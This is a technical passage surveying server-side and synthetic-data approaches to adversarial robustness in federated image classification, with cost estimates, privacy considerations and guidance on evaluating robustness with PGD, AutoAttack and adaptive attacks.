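On the digits, 64 shared images worked slightly better than adversarial training on every client. On CIFAR-10, 30 shared images gained only 4 points, while adversarial training on the clients gained 50. A client with an equal share of CIFAR-10 would have 2,500 images of its own, so the 30 shared images would make up about 1% of its training data.

The attack may also have been weak, since a robust accuracy of 56.1% at 16/255 is higher than many careful evaluations report at half that limit. The comparison still suggests that a few server examples cannot replace adversarial training on a harder task. It does not show what would happen if the server trained the averaged model itself on 50,000 proxy images, as DART does.

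### A budget for the server

In DART's main setup, each client has 500 images, and ten clients train for one epoch in each of 1,000 rounds. The clients therefore process $500\times10\times1{,}000=5$ million images in all, counting repeats. Clean training takes one pass each time an image is processed, and PGD-7 adds seven more, for a total of 35 million additional passes.

If the server runs 5 sessions of 20 epochs on 50,000 proxy images, it processes 5 million images in total, and PGD-7 training takes 8 passes for each.

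| Work | Images processed | Passes per image | Image-passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean training on the clients | 5 million | 1 | 5 million |
| Extra work for PGD-7 on the clients | 5 million | 7 | 35 million |
| PGD-7 on the server, 5 sessions | 5 million | 8 | 40 million |
| The same, also matching clean outputs | 5 million | 9 | 45 million |
| PGD-7 on the server, 1 final session | 1 million | 8 | 8 million |
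| Random-start FGSM on the server, 5 sessions | 5 million | 2 | 10 million |

Moving the work to the server does not eliminate it. With five PGD-7 sessions, the whole system does 45 million image-passes, including the clients' clean training, compared with 40 million if the clients did all the work. The fourth row leaves out the teacher's forward runs, which add up to a third of a pass per image. The server can avoid most of them by storing the teacher's outputs at the start of each session.

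The server's advantage is that it is much faster than a client device. *Fast is better than free* reports 104.9 seconds per epoch for PGD-7, so 100 epochs would take about 2.9 hours on similar hardware. A Jetson Orin Nano has a measured time of 0.39 seconds per batch for clean training. At that speed, the attack would add about 22 seconds to each round and 36 minutes over the 100 rounds that an average client joins.

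Moving the work to the server does not necessarily save energy. At 1.43 joules per batch, the clients' extra work would use about 0.22 kWh in total. A server card drawing 250 watts for 2.9 hours would use 0.73 kWh. These are rough estimates, and a newer card could use less.

Robust training on the server compares better with robust training on the clients as more clients take part. With 100 clients per round instead of 10, each still holding 500 images, PGD-7 on the clients would add 350 million image-passes. The server would still need 40 million, because its total depends only on the number of sessions, the epochs per session and the size of the proxy dataset.

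## Robust training on the server with synthetic data

If the server has no suitable public images, it can make synthetic ones and run the same training sessions on them. The images can come from four sources, which differ in what they require of the clients and what information they may reveal.

| Source of the images | Extra computation on the client | Extra upload | What may leak |
|---|---|---|---|
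| A generator pretrained on public images | none | none | the names of the classes |
| Images optimised from the trained model | none | none, but some methods need each client's separate model | whether an example was in the training data |
| A dataset condensed from saved models | none | none, but some methods need each client's separate model | the same, and any real images used as a starting point |
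| Samples made by the clients | often more than FGSM training | the samples, sometimes in place of the weights | traces of private examples |

Only one federated study appears to have tested clean training on the clients together with adversarial training on synthetic images at the server. It uses a condensed dataset, so its results come after the explanation of condensation.

### A generator pretrained on public images

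The server writes differently worded text prompts for each class, and an image generator turns them into pictures. *SD-CSFL* (2026) does this with Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, but uses the pictures to check clients' updates, not to train for robustness. The server does all the work, and the clients reveal at most which classes they have.

A general image generator may be unable to depict the subject of the clients' data, or may not be allowed to. *GPT-FL* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a chatbot apparently refuses to make medical images because of its usage policy.

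Bekdache and Shanbhag tested DART, their server-side training method for corruption robustness, with images from BigGAN, an older generator that makes pictures of a chosen class. The table compares this test with their main experiment, which used real CIFAR-100 images. A skew parameter of 100 means the data is spread almost evenly across clients.

| Server images | Skew parameter | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
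|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 100 | 89.8% → 86.4% | 70.8% → 73.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 90.3% → 89.2% | 70.5% → 77.4% |
| BigGAN | 10 | 89.5% → 86.3% | 70.1% → 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 89.5% → 88.3% | 69.6% → 75.8% |

Synthetic images from BigGAN raise accuracy on corrupted images by 4.8 points in one data split and 2.9 in the other. Real images raise it more in both splits and reduce clean accuracy by about a third as much. Bekdache and Shanbhag do not state what BigGAN was trained on. If it was CIFAR-10, the generator had already learned from the kind of data the clients hold, and the test was easier than a real deployment would be.

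#### Diffusion images in central adversarial training

Outside federated learning, generated images have improved adversarial training a great deal. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) generated training images with a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. With 20 million generated images, a mid-sized network reached 67.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. A larger network with 50 million generated images reached 70.69% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy. Similar networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone had reached about 57% robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised robust accuracy to 73.71% with generated images and a still larger network.

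A federated server can't copy this approach directly, because the diffusion model learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which in a federated experiment are the clients' private data. Training on those images let the model generate new ones of the right kind, and the classifier trained on the originals too. A server could ask the clients to train a diffusion model together, but that would probably take far more computation than the adversarial training it was meant to replace.

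The number of synthetic images is also a problem for phones. Fifty million CIFAR-sized images take up about 154 GB at one byte per colour value, which a data centre can store easily. The robustness gains also came with large networks that no phone could train.

### Images optimised from the trained model

The server can also work backwards from the model that the clients have trained. In model inversion, it starts from random noise, picks a class, and changes the pixels by gradient descent until the model assigns them to that class. *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* (2026) does this with vision transformers. Other methods train a small generator instead. In *DENSE* (2021), the clients upload their models once, and the server repeats three steps:

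1. It draws random numbers and class labels, and the generator turns them into images.
2. It updates the generator so that the clients' models, taken together, assign the images to the intended labels.
3. It trains the global model to match the clients' combined predictions on the images.

*Fine-tuning Global Model via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation for Non-IID Federated Learning* (2022) adds a search for hard images, to correct the global model where it has lost knowledge contained in the clients' models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023) also train their generator to produce varied images, since a generator can satisfy step 2 by making the same few images repeatedly.

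These steps need only models, so there is no reason to run them on a weak client. *Towards Fair Federated Learning With Zero Shot Data Augmentation* (2021) tested generating the samples on the client and on the server, and reported fairer models with both. DENSE weakens privacy because it needs each client's separate model, which rules out secure aggregation. Inverting only the averaged model allows secure aggregation but gives the server less information.

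DENSE is claimed to protect privacy because its generated images share features with the clients' data without copying them, but private information can also leak through the teacher's outputs. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) found significant leakage of this kind from a student model trained only on synthetic images. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that DENSE and a similar method, Co-Boosting, have been tested with membership inference attacks, which guess whether a particular example was in the training data, but offer no formal privacy guarantee.

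#### Data-free robust distillation

None of these methods is designed for adversarial robustness. To add it, the server would run the same adversarial training sessions on the generated images as on proxy data. In *DataFreeShield*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied the centralized version of this problem, which is how to make a trained model robust without any data. They found it difficult even with real images from a similar domain, so they generated surrogate images from the model and adapted the adversarial training to them. Their method did better than the alternatives they tried, but it starts from one well-trained model, which a federated server may not have.

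Changing noise until a model classifies it as a cat is an adversarial attack with no limit on the perturbation. Faint patterns alone can produce that classification in a model trained without adversarial examples, so the server would probably be training on images made largely of the features that adversarial training is supposed to suppress.

One possible remedy is to make new images after every session. As the model becomes more robust, faint patterns should no longer be enough for it to assign an image to a class, so the new images should look more like the real classes. This seems to be untested in federated learning.

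### Condensing a dataset from saved models

Dataset condensation, also called dataset distillation, aims to replace a large set of examples with a small one that has the same effect on training. A federated server has no access to the large dataset, but it can measure that dataset's effect because it has the global model from before and after each round. *DYNAFED* (Pi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to help federated averaging cope with uneven data.

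Let $w_t$ and $w_{t+s}$ be two saved global models, $s$ rounds apart. The server looks for images $X$ and labels $Y$ such that training on them moves the first model to the second:

$$\min_{X,Y}\;\|\hat w-w_{t+s}\|^2,\qquad \hat w=\text{the result of } k \text{ training steps from } w_t \text{ on } (X,Y)$$

```
CONDENSE (W[1..L] = saved global models)
  X = random noise
  Y = equal probabilities for all classes
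  repeat N times:
    pick t at random from 1 .. L-s
    v = W[t]
    repeat k times:
      v = v - eta * gradient in v of loss(v, X, Y)
    D = squared distance between v and W[t+s]
    X = X - rho * gradient of D in X
    Y = Y - rho * gradient of D in Y
```

A model with one weight shows what the procedure can and can't recover. Let the model predict $wx$, with loss $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1. Suppose the saved weight went from 0 to 0.6. One training step from 0 on a synthetic example $(x,y)$ changes the weight by $0.1\,xy$, so any example with $xy=6$ reproduces the change, such as $(2,3)$ or $(6,1)$. If the next saved weight is 0.9, the example must also satisfy $xy-0.6x^2=3$, which leaves $x\approx2.24$ and $y\approx2.68$ (or both with a minus sign). More saved models constrain the synthetic data further. But the clients could have had a thousand different examples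 with the same overall effect, and the objective doesn't require the synthetic example to resemble any of them.

In a deep network, the server has to find out how a change in a pixel would alter the weights after training. For a single step ($k=1$), with $d=\hat w-w_{t+s}$ held fixed,

$$\nabla_X\|\hat w-w_{t+s}\|^2=-2\eta\,\nabla_X\big(d^{\top}\nabla_w\ell(w_t;X,Y)\big)$$

This means differentiating through a gradient, which takes more computation than an ordinary pass. With $k$ steps, the server has to differentiate through all of them, and a straightforward program keeps every step in memory. Condensed datasets are therefore small.

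Pi and colleagues save only the models from the first rounds, because later rounds change the model too little to provide much information. They use the saved models to make the synthetic data once, then fine-tune every later averaged model on it. They don't regard the synthetic data as a replacement for the clients' data, because the set is too small and the optimisation that produces it is never solved exactly. The saved models also come from federated averaging, while the inner loop of the optimisation is ordinary training on one dataset.

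The method needs only the averaged models, so it should work with secure aggregation. Pi and colleagues also argue that it protects privacy because the synthetic data mix information from all clients and don't look real. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* gives this some support, noting that two central methods of this type match only the early and middle stages of training, before the model has memorised unusual examples. Neither argument guarantees privacy.

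#### Two other uses, and what adversarial training would need

In *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the same procedure to find dishonest clients. Their server saves 25 to 30 global models, leaving out client updates that look suspicious, and condenses these models into 100 synthetic samples. It then computes the loss of each client's model on the samples, since a manipulated model tends to have a higher loss. They state that the samples only need to separate honest models from malicious ones and don't have to match the clients' data.

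Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Server Steps In*, use 1,000 condensed samples to make a model fairer. In each later round, the server computes the gradient of a fairness loss on the samples and adds it to the clients' combined update. Fairness improved sharply between 100 and 1,000 samples, then levelled off. On CIFAR-10, the saved models and samples took up 450 MB. Yu and colleagues suggest that clients add noise to their gradients to protect privacy. On census data, the strongest noise they tried lowered the accuracy of ordinary federated averaging from 74.9% to 69.6%.

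The easiest adaptation would be to replace the fairness loss with an adversarial one. With PGD-10, a gradient on 1,000 samples takes 11,000 image-passes per round, which is almost nothing for a server. But this one step would have to counteract dozens of clean updates on every client, so full training sessions seem more promising. Those would need several changes to the data:

- **Valid pixel values.** The optimiser can push values outside the range of an image, where a limit of 8/255 means little. The server should clip $X$ after each update. It could also search among the inputs of a pretrained generator, as *Unlocking the Potential of Federated Learning* (2023) does, so that the results stay closer to natural images.
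- **More samples.** A hundred samples can rank clients by their loss. Adversarial training has to teach the model how to behave in the neighbourhood of each real image, and a network could simply memorise 100 images with their perturbed versions.
- **Adversarial saved models.** The saved sequence records clean training, so data that reproduce it may have quite a different effect in adversarial training. If a few strong clients can run PGD, the server could save their models too and use adversarial examples in the inner loop.
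- **Labels from the teacher.** The optimised labels only have to produce the right weight changes. For robust training, it is probably safer to use the averaged model's predictions on the finished images.

These changes follow from how the method works, and all of them still need testing.

### TrajSyn: the federated test under attack

*TrajSyn* (Gupta, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 11 clients, one of which was the server. The clients trained on clean images, and the server saved each client's sequence of models. The server used these sequences to synthesize 500 images, 50 per class, then adversarially trained the final averaged model on them. The paper compares this approach with FAT, the 2020 method in which every client trains adversarially, and measures robust accuracy under PGD-10 with a perturbation limit of 2/255.

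| Network | Training | Client time per step | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet | Clean | 10.07 ms | 74.75% | 41.73% |
| ConvNet | TrajSyn | 10.07 ms | 70.49% | 51.75% |
| ConvNet | TrajSyn, second federated run | 20.14 ms | 72.43% | 51.71% |
| ConvNet | FAT | 16.45 ms | 70.47% | 58.96% |
| AlexNet | Clean | 9.76 ms | 74.36% | 35.31% |
| AlexNet | TrajSyn | 9.76 ms | 66.23% | 53.09% |
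| AlexNet | TrajSyn, second federated run | 19.52 ms | 71.42% | 51.54% |
| AlexNet | FAT | 15.12 ms | 68.85% | 58.26% |

TrajSyn achieves 58% of FAT's gain in robust accuracy on ConvNet and 77% on AlexNet, with no extra work for the clients. Its clean accuracy is the same as FAT's on ConvNet and 2.6 points lower on AlexNet.

The second federated run repeats the whole training, with adversarial training on the synthetic images after every round. It recovers some clean accuracy but no robustness. It also doubles the clients' work, which makes it slower for them than FAT. If clients have that much time available, it would be better used for adversarial training.

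FAT takes surprisingly little time here, about 1.6 times as long as the clean step. Based on the pass count, one attack step on half of each batch would take roughly that long, while PGD-10 on half the batch would take 6 times as long as the clean step. The times come from an NVIDIA L4, a data-centre card, so TrajSyn might save considerably more time on a phone.

The test is also much easier than the usual one. With a perturbation limit of 2/255, the undefended ConvNet still classifies 42% of the attacked images correctly, whereas such models usually score about zero at the standard 8/255. It is unknown whether 500 synthetic images would help much at 8/255.

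#### The server's own images

A bigger reservation is that Gupta and colleagues assume the server holds real data from the same source as the clients' data. They do so because accuracy depends on what the 500 synthetic images are made from. A model trained on the condensed images reached 58% clean accuracy when the server started from real images, but only 28% when it started from random noise. With the data split into 11 equal shares, the server holds about 4,500 labelled CIFAR-10 images, nine times as many as the synthetic set.

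A server with real CIFAR-10 images could run adversarial training on them directly. The published comparison leaves this baseline out, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from condensation and how much from having the real images. Running that baseline would be a sensible first step for anyone who wants to build on TrajSyn. Synthetic data are most needed when the server has no suitable real data, but the synthesis would then have to start from noise, which is much weaker.

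The starting images also matter for privacy. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* found that condensed data leak mainly through the real images they start from. In TrajSyn, those images belong to the server, so this leak would expose the server's data and not the clients'. But the server also keeps each client's separate models from throughout training, which is incompatible with secure aggregation, and a curious server could examine them for traces of private data. Gupta and colleagues call the method privacy-preserving, which is fair only in the sense that the clients' raw images stay on their devices.

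Gupta and colleagues also assume that all clients have the same mix of classes. With label skew, the saved sequences would pull the synthetic images in different directions, a case they leave to future work.

### Samples made by the clients

The clients can instead make the synthetic samples themselves. They have access to the private data, so the samples can resemble it more closely, but making them puts computation back on the weak devices.

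*Federated Learning via Synthetic Data* (Goetz and Tewari, 2020) presents a way to shrink the upload. Each client trains as usual, then adjusts 50 synthetic digit images until training on them reproduces its weight update. It sends the images in place of the weights. Each image has 784 pixels and 10 label values, so the upload is 39,701 numbers, including one for the size of the update, or 2.4% of the 1.66 million weights. Finding the images takes 300 rounds of adjustment, which raises the client's computation to about 5.5 times that of ordinary training.

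A client with that much computing power could run FGSM training at 2 passes per batch and have plenty left over. Other methods can also reduce uploads. In *FedSynth*, Hu, Goetz and colleagues (2022) compared a similar method with random masking, which leaves out a random part of the update. On handwritten characters, with uploads about 6 times smaller, synthetic samples gave 68.6% accuracy and masking gave 68.2%. With uploads about 12 times smaller, masking was 4 percentage points more accurate.

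Such samples may also be poorly suited to adversarial training, because they encode one update from one set of weights and need not look like digits.

Making the samples once, after local training, is more reasonable. In *One-Shot Collaborative Data Distillation* (2024), each client spends two to three minutes on 1,000 steps of condensation, though a phone could need much longer. Other methods rely on pretrained networks. *One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication* (2024) has each client select informative examples and compress them with a pretrained autoencoder, a network that encodes an image in fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* also uses an autoencoder, so the server ends up with images. This matters for adversarial training because the attack limit applies to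 pixels, and a server that receives only a classifier's internal features has no pixels to perturb.

#### Privacy of uploaded samples

A client would naturally start its synthetic images from its own photographs, which can then leak through the finished images. Starting from noise is safer but makes the samples less useful. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) studies attacks that use a condensed dataset to work out which examples went into it. *Secure Federated Data Distillation* (2025) warns that private data could also leak when the server refines a shared synthetic set with the clients' gradients, because the server could reconstruct the data from those gradients. It proposes adding noise to prevent this.

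*FedDM* (2023) gives a formal privacy guarantee through differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit how much any one example can affect the result. If the synthetic samples satisfy this guarantee, so does anything the server computes from them. The server can therefore run any number of adversarial training sessions on the same samples without weakening the clients' privacy. Collecting new samples does weaken it, because the bound on the privacy loss grows roughly with $\sqrt R$ over $R$ rounds. The bound for 100 uploads is about ten times the bound for one, so it makes sense to collect the samples once and reuse them.

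### How synthetic data fail

A generator may never produce some classes, especially if few clients have them. Real server data can have the same gap. For example, the STL-10 photographs used in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* include no frogs, one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. After robust training, the model has little or no robust accuracy on the missing class, and its clean accuracy on that class may drop because the server doesn't train on it. Accuracy has to be reported for each class because the overall average hides this gap. If nine classes have 50% robust accuracy and frogs have none, the average is still 45%. The server can also count its synthetic images of each class before training starts.

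**Wrong labels.** When clients hold different classes, their models disagree, and images made from those models get unreliable labels. Both *One-shot Federated Learning via Synthetic Distiller-Distillate Communication* and *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* identify this weakness in earlier methods. The symptom is a low training loss on the server followed by a drop in clean accuracy on real images. Checking the labels with the averaged model is no use if the images were optimised to get those labels from that same model. A separately trained classifier, or a person looking at a few dozen images per class, is a better check.

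**Low variety.** A generator can make thousands of images that are nearly the same. The server can detect this by testing the model on held-out synthetic images that differ clearly from the training images. If robust accuracy approaches 100% on the training images but stays low on the held-out ones, the model has memorised the few distinct images it was trained on. Another sign is that adding images stops helping. Gupta and colleagues saw no improvement beyond 50 images per class, whereas adversarial training on real data usually keeps improving well past that size.

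**The model may be robust only on synthetic images.** This failure is the hardest to notice because everything the server can measure looks good. The model may have 55% robust accuracy on new synthetic images and 25% on the clients' photographs because the two differ in texture, lighting or background. Measuring the gap requires real images. If the server has none, a few clients can attack a small batch of their own images after a session and report how many the model still classifies correctly. With PGD-10 and 50 images, this takes about as much computation as one epoch of clean training on 500 images.

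## Testing whether a cheaper method is robust

A client that attacks 50 of its own images with PGD-10 can detect a serious failure during training, but a published robust accuracy needs a stronger test. This matters most for the cheaper methods. Training with fewer attack steps, separate modules or substitute data can produce a model that resists the attack used in training and little else. A sound test has five steps:

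1. Decide what the attacker knows and how far the attacker may change an input.
2. Run PGD with more steps than the clients used in training, from several random starts.
3. Run AutoAttack.
4. Design an attack against the particular defence.
5. Report clean and robust accuracy for each client as well as on average.

### Attackers who know the weights

Every client receives the shared model, so the test should give the attacker the model's weights. Raj and colleagues note that users of the finished service may also have them.

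Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, object that real applications such as Google's Gboard keyboard usually encrypt or encapsulate the model, so an attacker would have to break into the app to get it. The objection holds for most users, but the app runs on hardware the attacker owns, and one person who extracts the weights can share them with everyone else.

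Hiding the weights also protects less than it seems to, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. In Li and colleagues' attack, the attackers behave honestly during training, then pool their data to train a substitute model and use it to make adversarial examples for the shared one. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, 70% of the examples transferred when the attackers had the data of 5% of the clients, and 80% when they had 7%. The paper's abstract instead reports over 80% with 3% of the data. These percentages count only images that both models originally classified correctly and on which the attack fooled the substitute.

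*Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who is a single current or former client and uses its own local model as the substitute. The paper derives an upper bound on how much an adversarial example's loss can differ between the attacker's model and the victim's. The bound shrinks as the two clients' mixes of classes become more alike. In experiments, the rank correlation between the difference in class mix and the difference in loss was moderate, above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other. An average over clients therefore probably understates the risk to those whose data resemble the attacker's.

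The table shows results for VGG11 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The attack is 100 steps of BIM, which is PGD without the random start.

| Training | Even data: clean | Even data: transferred attack | Skewed data: clean | Skewed data: transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean (FedProx) | 94.49% | below 1% | 87.01% | below 1% |
| Adversarial, on the clients | 93.53% | 84.22% | 86.14% | 49.00% |
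| Adversarial, with an input filter | 92.62% | 85.39% | 83.56% | 53.59% |

The adversarially trained models do much worse under label skew, even though the theory suggests that attacks should transfer less well there. Skew probably weakens the models more than it weakens the attack. However, the clients trained for three local epochs per round on skewed data but only one on even data, so skew was not the only difference.

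These scores do not measure white-box robustness. The 84.22% is higher than the 73.71% that a far larger model, trained centrally with generated images, reached under AutoAttack. VGG11 would almost certainly score much lower against an attacker who had its weights. Transferred attacks are a useful extra test when clients personalise their models and the attacker has only the shared version, but the white-box result should still be the main one.

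### More steps than in training

If the clients trained with PGD-10, the test might use 20, 50 and 100 steps. Robust accuracy should level off as the number of steps grows. If it is still falling at 100 steps, the attack needs more steps or a different step size.

A large number of steps does not by itself make an attack strong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step size the loss stops rising after a few steps, often well below the loss a better attack achieves. Of the settings they compared, PGD with momentum and a step size of a quarter of the perturbation limit (2/255 for a limit of 8/255) most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

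High accuracy under FGSM doesn't show that an FGSM-trained model is robust, because after catastrophic overfitting that accuracy is high even though accuracy under PGD is about zero. A test with only a few PGD steps can also miss the problem.

FGSM scores are also hard to interpret for models trained with PGD. Dang and colleagues trained a central CIFAR-10 model partly on PGD examples and report 67.96% robust accuracy, but they tested it with FGSM. That score is little help in judging how the model would rank against one that scores 50% under AutoAttack.

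### Gradient masking

PGD follows the gradient, so it misses damaging changes to the input when the gradient is zero or misleading. This is called gradient masking. It can occur even in a model with a single input value.

Suppose the input is $x=0.5$ and the attacker may change it by 0.1. The correct class leads the only other class by a score of

$$m(x)=40\,(x-0.45)$$

The lead $m$ is 2 at $x=0.5$ and $-2$ at $x=0.4$, so lowering $x$ by 0.1 makes the model misclassify the input. The model gives the correct class a probability of $p=1/(1+e^{-m})$, and the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss at $x=0.5$ is $-40(1-p)\approx-4.8$. Because the gradient is negative, PGD lowers $x$, and the attack succeeds.

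Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change the model's prediction for any $x$, so the model is exactly as easy to fool. But the lead at $x=0.5$ is now 200, so $1-p$ is about $10^{-87}$, and the computer rounds $p$ to 1 and the gradient to 0. PGD therefore stays at $x=0.5$, and the test counts the input as robust.

Croce and Hein found that nearly all the gradient entries of a published CIFAR-10 defence were zero, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its predictions, gave a much more accurate measure of its robustness.

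Some simple checks can reveal gradient masking. An attack that uses no gradients should not beat a well-tuned white-box attack, and FGSM should not beat PGD. If the attacker may change every pixel by any amount, accuracy should fall to about zero, because the attacker could replace the image entirely. If a model still scores 30% in that test, the attack has failed to find adversarial examples that exist, so the score is not evidence of robustness.

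### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without any tuning by the person who built the defence. It combines four attacks:

- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of twice the limit. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then continues from the best point so far.
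- **APGD with a different loss** aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
- **FAB** is another white-box attack, also run against nine wrong classes.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 altered versions of each image and needs only the model's outputs.

The loss in the second attack deals with the scaling problem. In its basic form, for scores $z$ and correct class $y$, it is

$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

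where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is $-2/4=-0.5$. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves it at $-0.5$, so large scores no longer hide the gradient.

Each APGD run has 100 steps of one pass each, so the first two attacks take up to 1,000 passes per image. For 1,000 test images, that is as much computation as 20 epochs of clean training on 50,000 images, and the other two attacks add more. The test should run on a server, which can easily handle it for the shared model, rather than on a phone.

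Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

### Reading the gap between PGD and AutoAttack

Tang and colleagues tested the FedProphet baselines with both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, which makes their results unusually informative. These results are for CIFAR-10 with balanced devices, and all the methods used PGD-10 for adversarial training.

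| Method | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Drop in points | Share of PGD-20 score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 56.76% | 55.01% | 1.75 | 3% |
| FedRolex | 54.13% | 53.51% | 0.62 | 1% |
| HeteroFL | 39.36% | 38.47% | 0.89 | 2% |
| FedRBN | 42.88% | 39.82% | 3.06 | 7% |
| FedDF | 24.88% | 18.72% | 6.16 | 25% |
| FedET | 7.29% | 5.12% | 2.17 | 30% |

FedDF and FedET let clients train networks of different sizes, which the server combines by distillation on a small public dataset. Both lose at least a quarter of their robust accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas joint training loses 3%.

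A large gap suggests that PGD missed many adversarial examples. Possible causes include gradient masking and a badly chosen step size or loss. Separate results for the four attacks would help distinguish these causes. If Square Attack breaks images that every gradient-based attack missed, masking is likely. If most of the drop comes from APGD with the scale-independent loss, the model's scores may be too large for cross-entropy. Tang and colleagues report only the combined result, so the reason for FedDF's drop remains unknown.

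The choice of attack can also change which method ranks higher. FedDrop beats FedRolex under PGD-20, 54.21% to 54.13%, but loses to it under AutoAttack, 53.23% to 53.51%. These differences are too small to support either ranking without repeated training runs.

### Adapting the attack to the defence

A small gap suggests that the method is robust but doesn't prove it, because AutoAttack was not designed for any particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by someone who knows how it works and is restricted only by the threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes tests without adaptive attacks as being of very limited use.

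Good adaptive attacks are difficult to design. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen published defences whose own papers had already attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy worked on all of them, and the paper concludes that the process cannot be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automates part of it with a tool that tunes attacks to each model. On 10 of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it was about as strong or stronger. Such a tool is a sensible addition to manual analysis, but someone still has to consider how each part of the defence could fail.

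For the federated methods described so far, that might mean the following:

- **Modules trained separately.** The attack should use the final loss of the assembled network.
- **FedRBN with a detector.** The attacker should try to fool the classifier and the detector together, so that the model also chooses the wrong normalisation statistics.
- **Frozen public features.** An attacker can download the same feature extractor and look for changes that move the features as far as possible. This works even if the last layer is secret.
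- **The input filter of Xiong and colleagues.** The filter splits each image into components by singular value decomposition and rescales them with learned weights. The attack should run through the filter. If its gradients are unstable, which can happen when two singular values are almost equal, the attacker can substitute a smooth approximation for the backward run.

When a model is tested with several attacks, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. Suppose that, out of ten images, one attack fools the model on images 1, 2 and 3, and another fools it on images 3, 4 and 5. Robust accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but the correct figure is 50%, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

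### Results for each client

Average robust accuracy can hide a group of clients with almost no protection. If 90 clients have 50% robust accuracy and 10 have 5%, the average is 45.5%. Those 10 might be the only clients with a certain camera or a rare class of image.

Small test sets make the worst client's robust accuracy look lower than it is. If 100 clients each have 50 test images and a true robust accuracy of 45%, the lowest score would typically be about 27% by chance alone. Reporting the average of the lowest tenth of clients and the number of test images each one had, then testing that group again on new images, is better. If their scores return to the overall average, the original difference was mostly noise.

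If clients report their counts of correct predictions through secure aggregation, the server can still get totals for groups of clients, such as those with the same type of device.

### Why corruption scores are not enough

A model can score well on corrupted images and still fail against almost any attack. On CIFAR-10, Bekdache and Shanbhag's ResNet-18 had 70.5% accuracy on corrupted images after ordinary federated averaging. Li, Gao and Wang's federated ResNet-50, trained only on clean images, had 92.31% accuracy on clean images and 0.02% under the PGD-10 attack. A study that ran both tests on the same federated models would be better evidence, but none appears to be available. Still, the difference between the networks is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

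A linear model shows why the two tests differ so much. Suppose its score depends equally strongly on each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, rising with some and falling with others. If random noise moves every value up or down by $\varepsilon$, the effects mostly cancel out, and the score typically moves about $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$ times as far as it would if only one value changed. FGSM makes all 3,072 effects add up, so with changes of the same size it moves the score about 55 times as far as the noise does.

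Testing on more corruption benchmarks does not show whether a method withstands adversarial attacks. Bekdache and Shanbhag also tested DART on a second set of corruptions, where it raised accuracy from 69.0% to 72.8% with nearly even data. On short sequences of gradually changing images, the share of predictions that flipped from one frame to the next fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. These are real improvements, but none of the three tests includes a search for the change that harms the model most.

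### What to report about cost

A claim that a method is cheaper needs as much detail as a claim that it is robust.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Passes per weight update | Attack steps, adversarial fraction and any extra clean pass |
| Rounds | Rounds to reach the reported accuracy, local epochs, and clients per round |
| Peak memory | The whole process, with the batch size and the memory free on the device |
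| Time | Seconds per update on a named device, including data loading and swapping |
| Energy | Joules per update on the same device, plus energy used while waiting |
| Upload | Bytes per round, including anything sent besides the weights |
| Server computation | Hours on named hardware, and whether clients wait for it |

Methods that look similar on one measure can differ on another. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested three aggregation methods meant to reduce drift between clients. The methods needed up to twice as much communication per round as federated averaging and required each client to store extra data as large as the model. They were also less robust with vision transformers.

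#### Leaving out memory swapping

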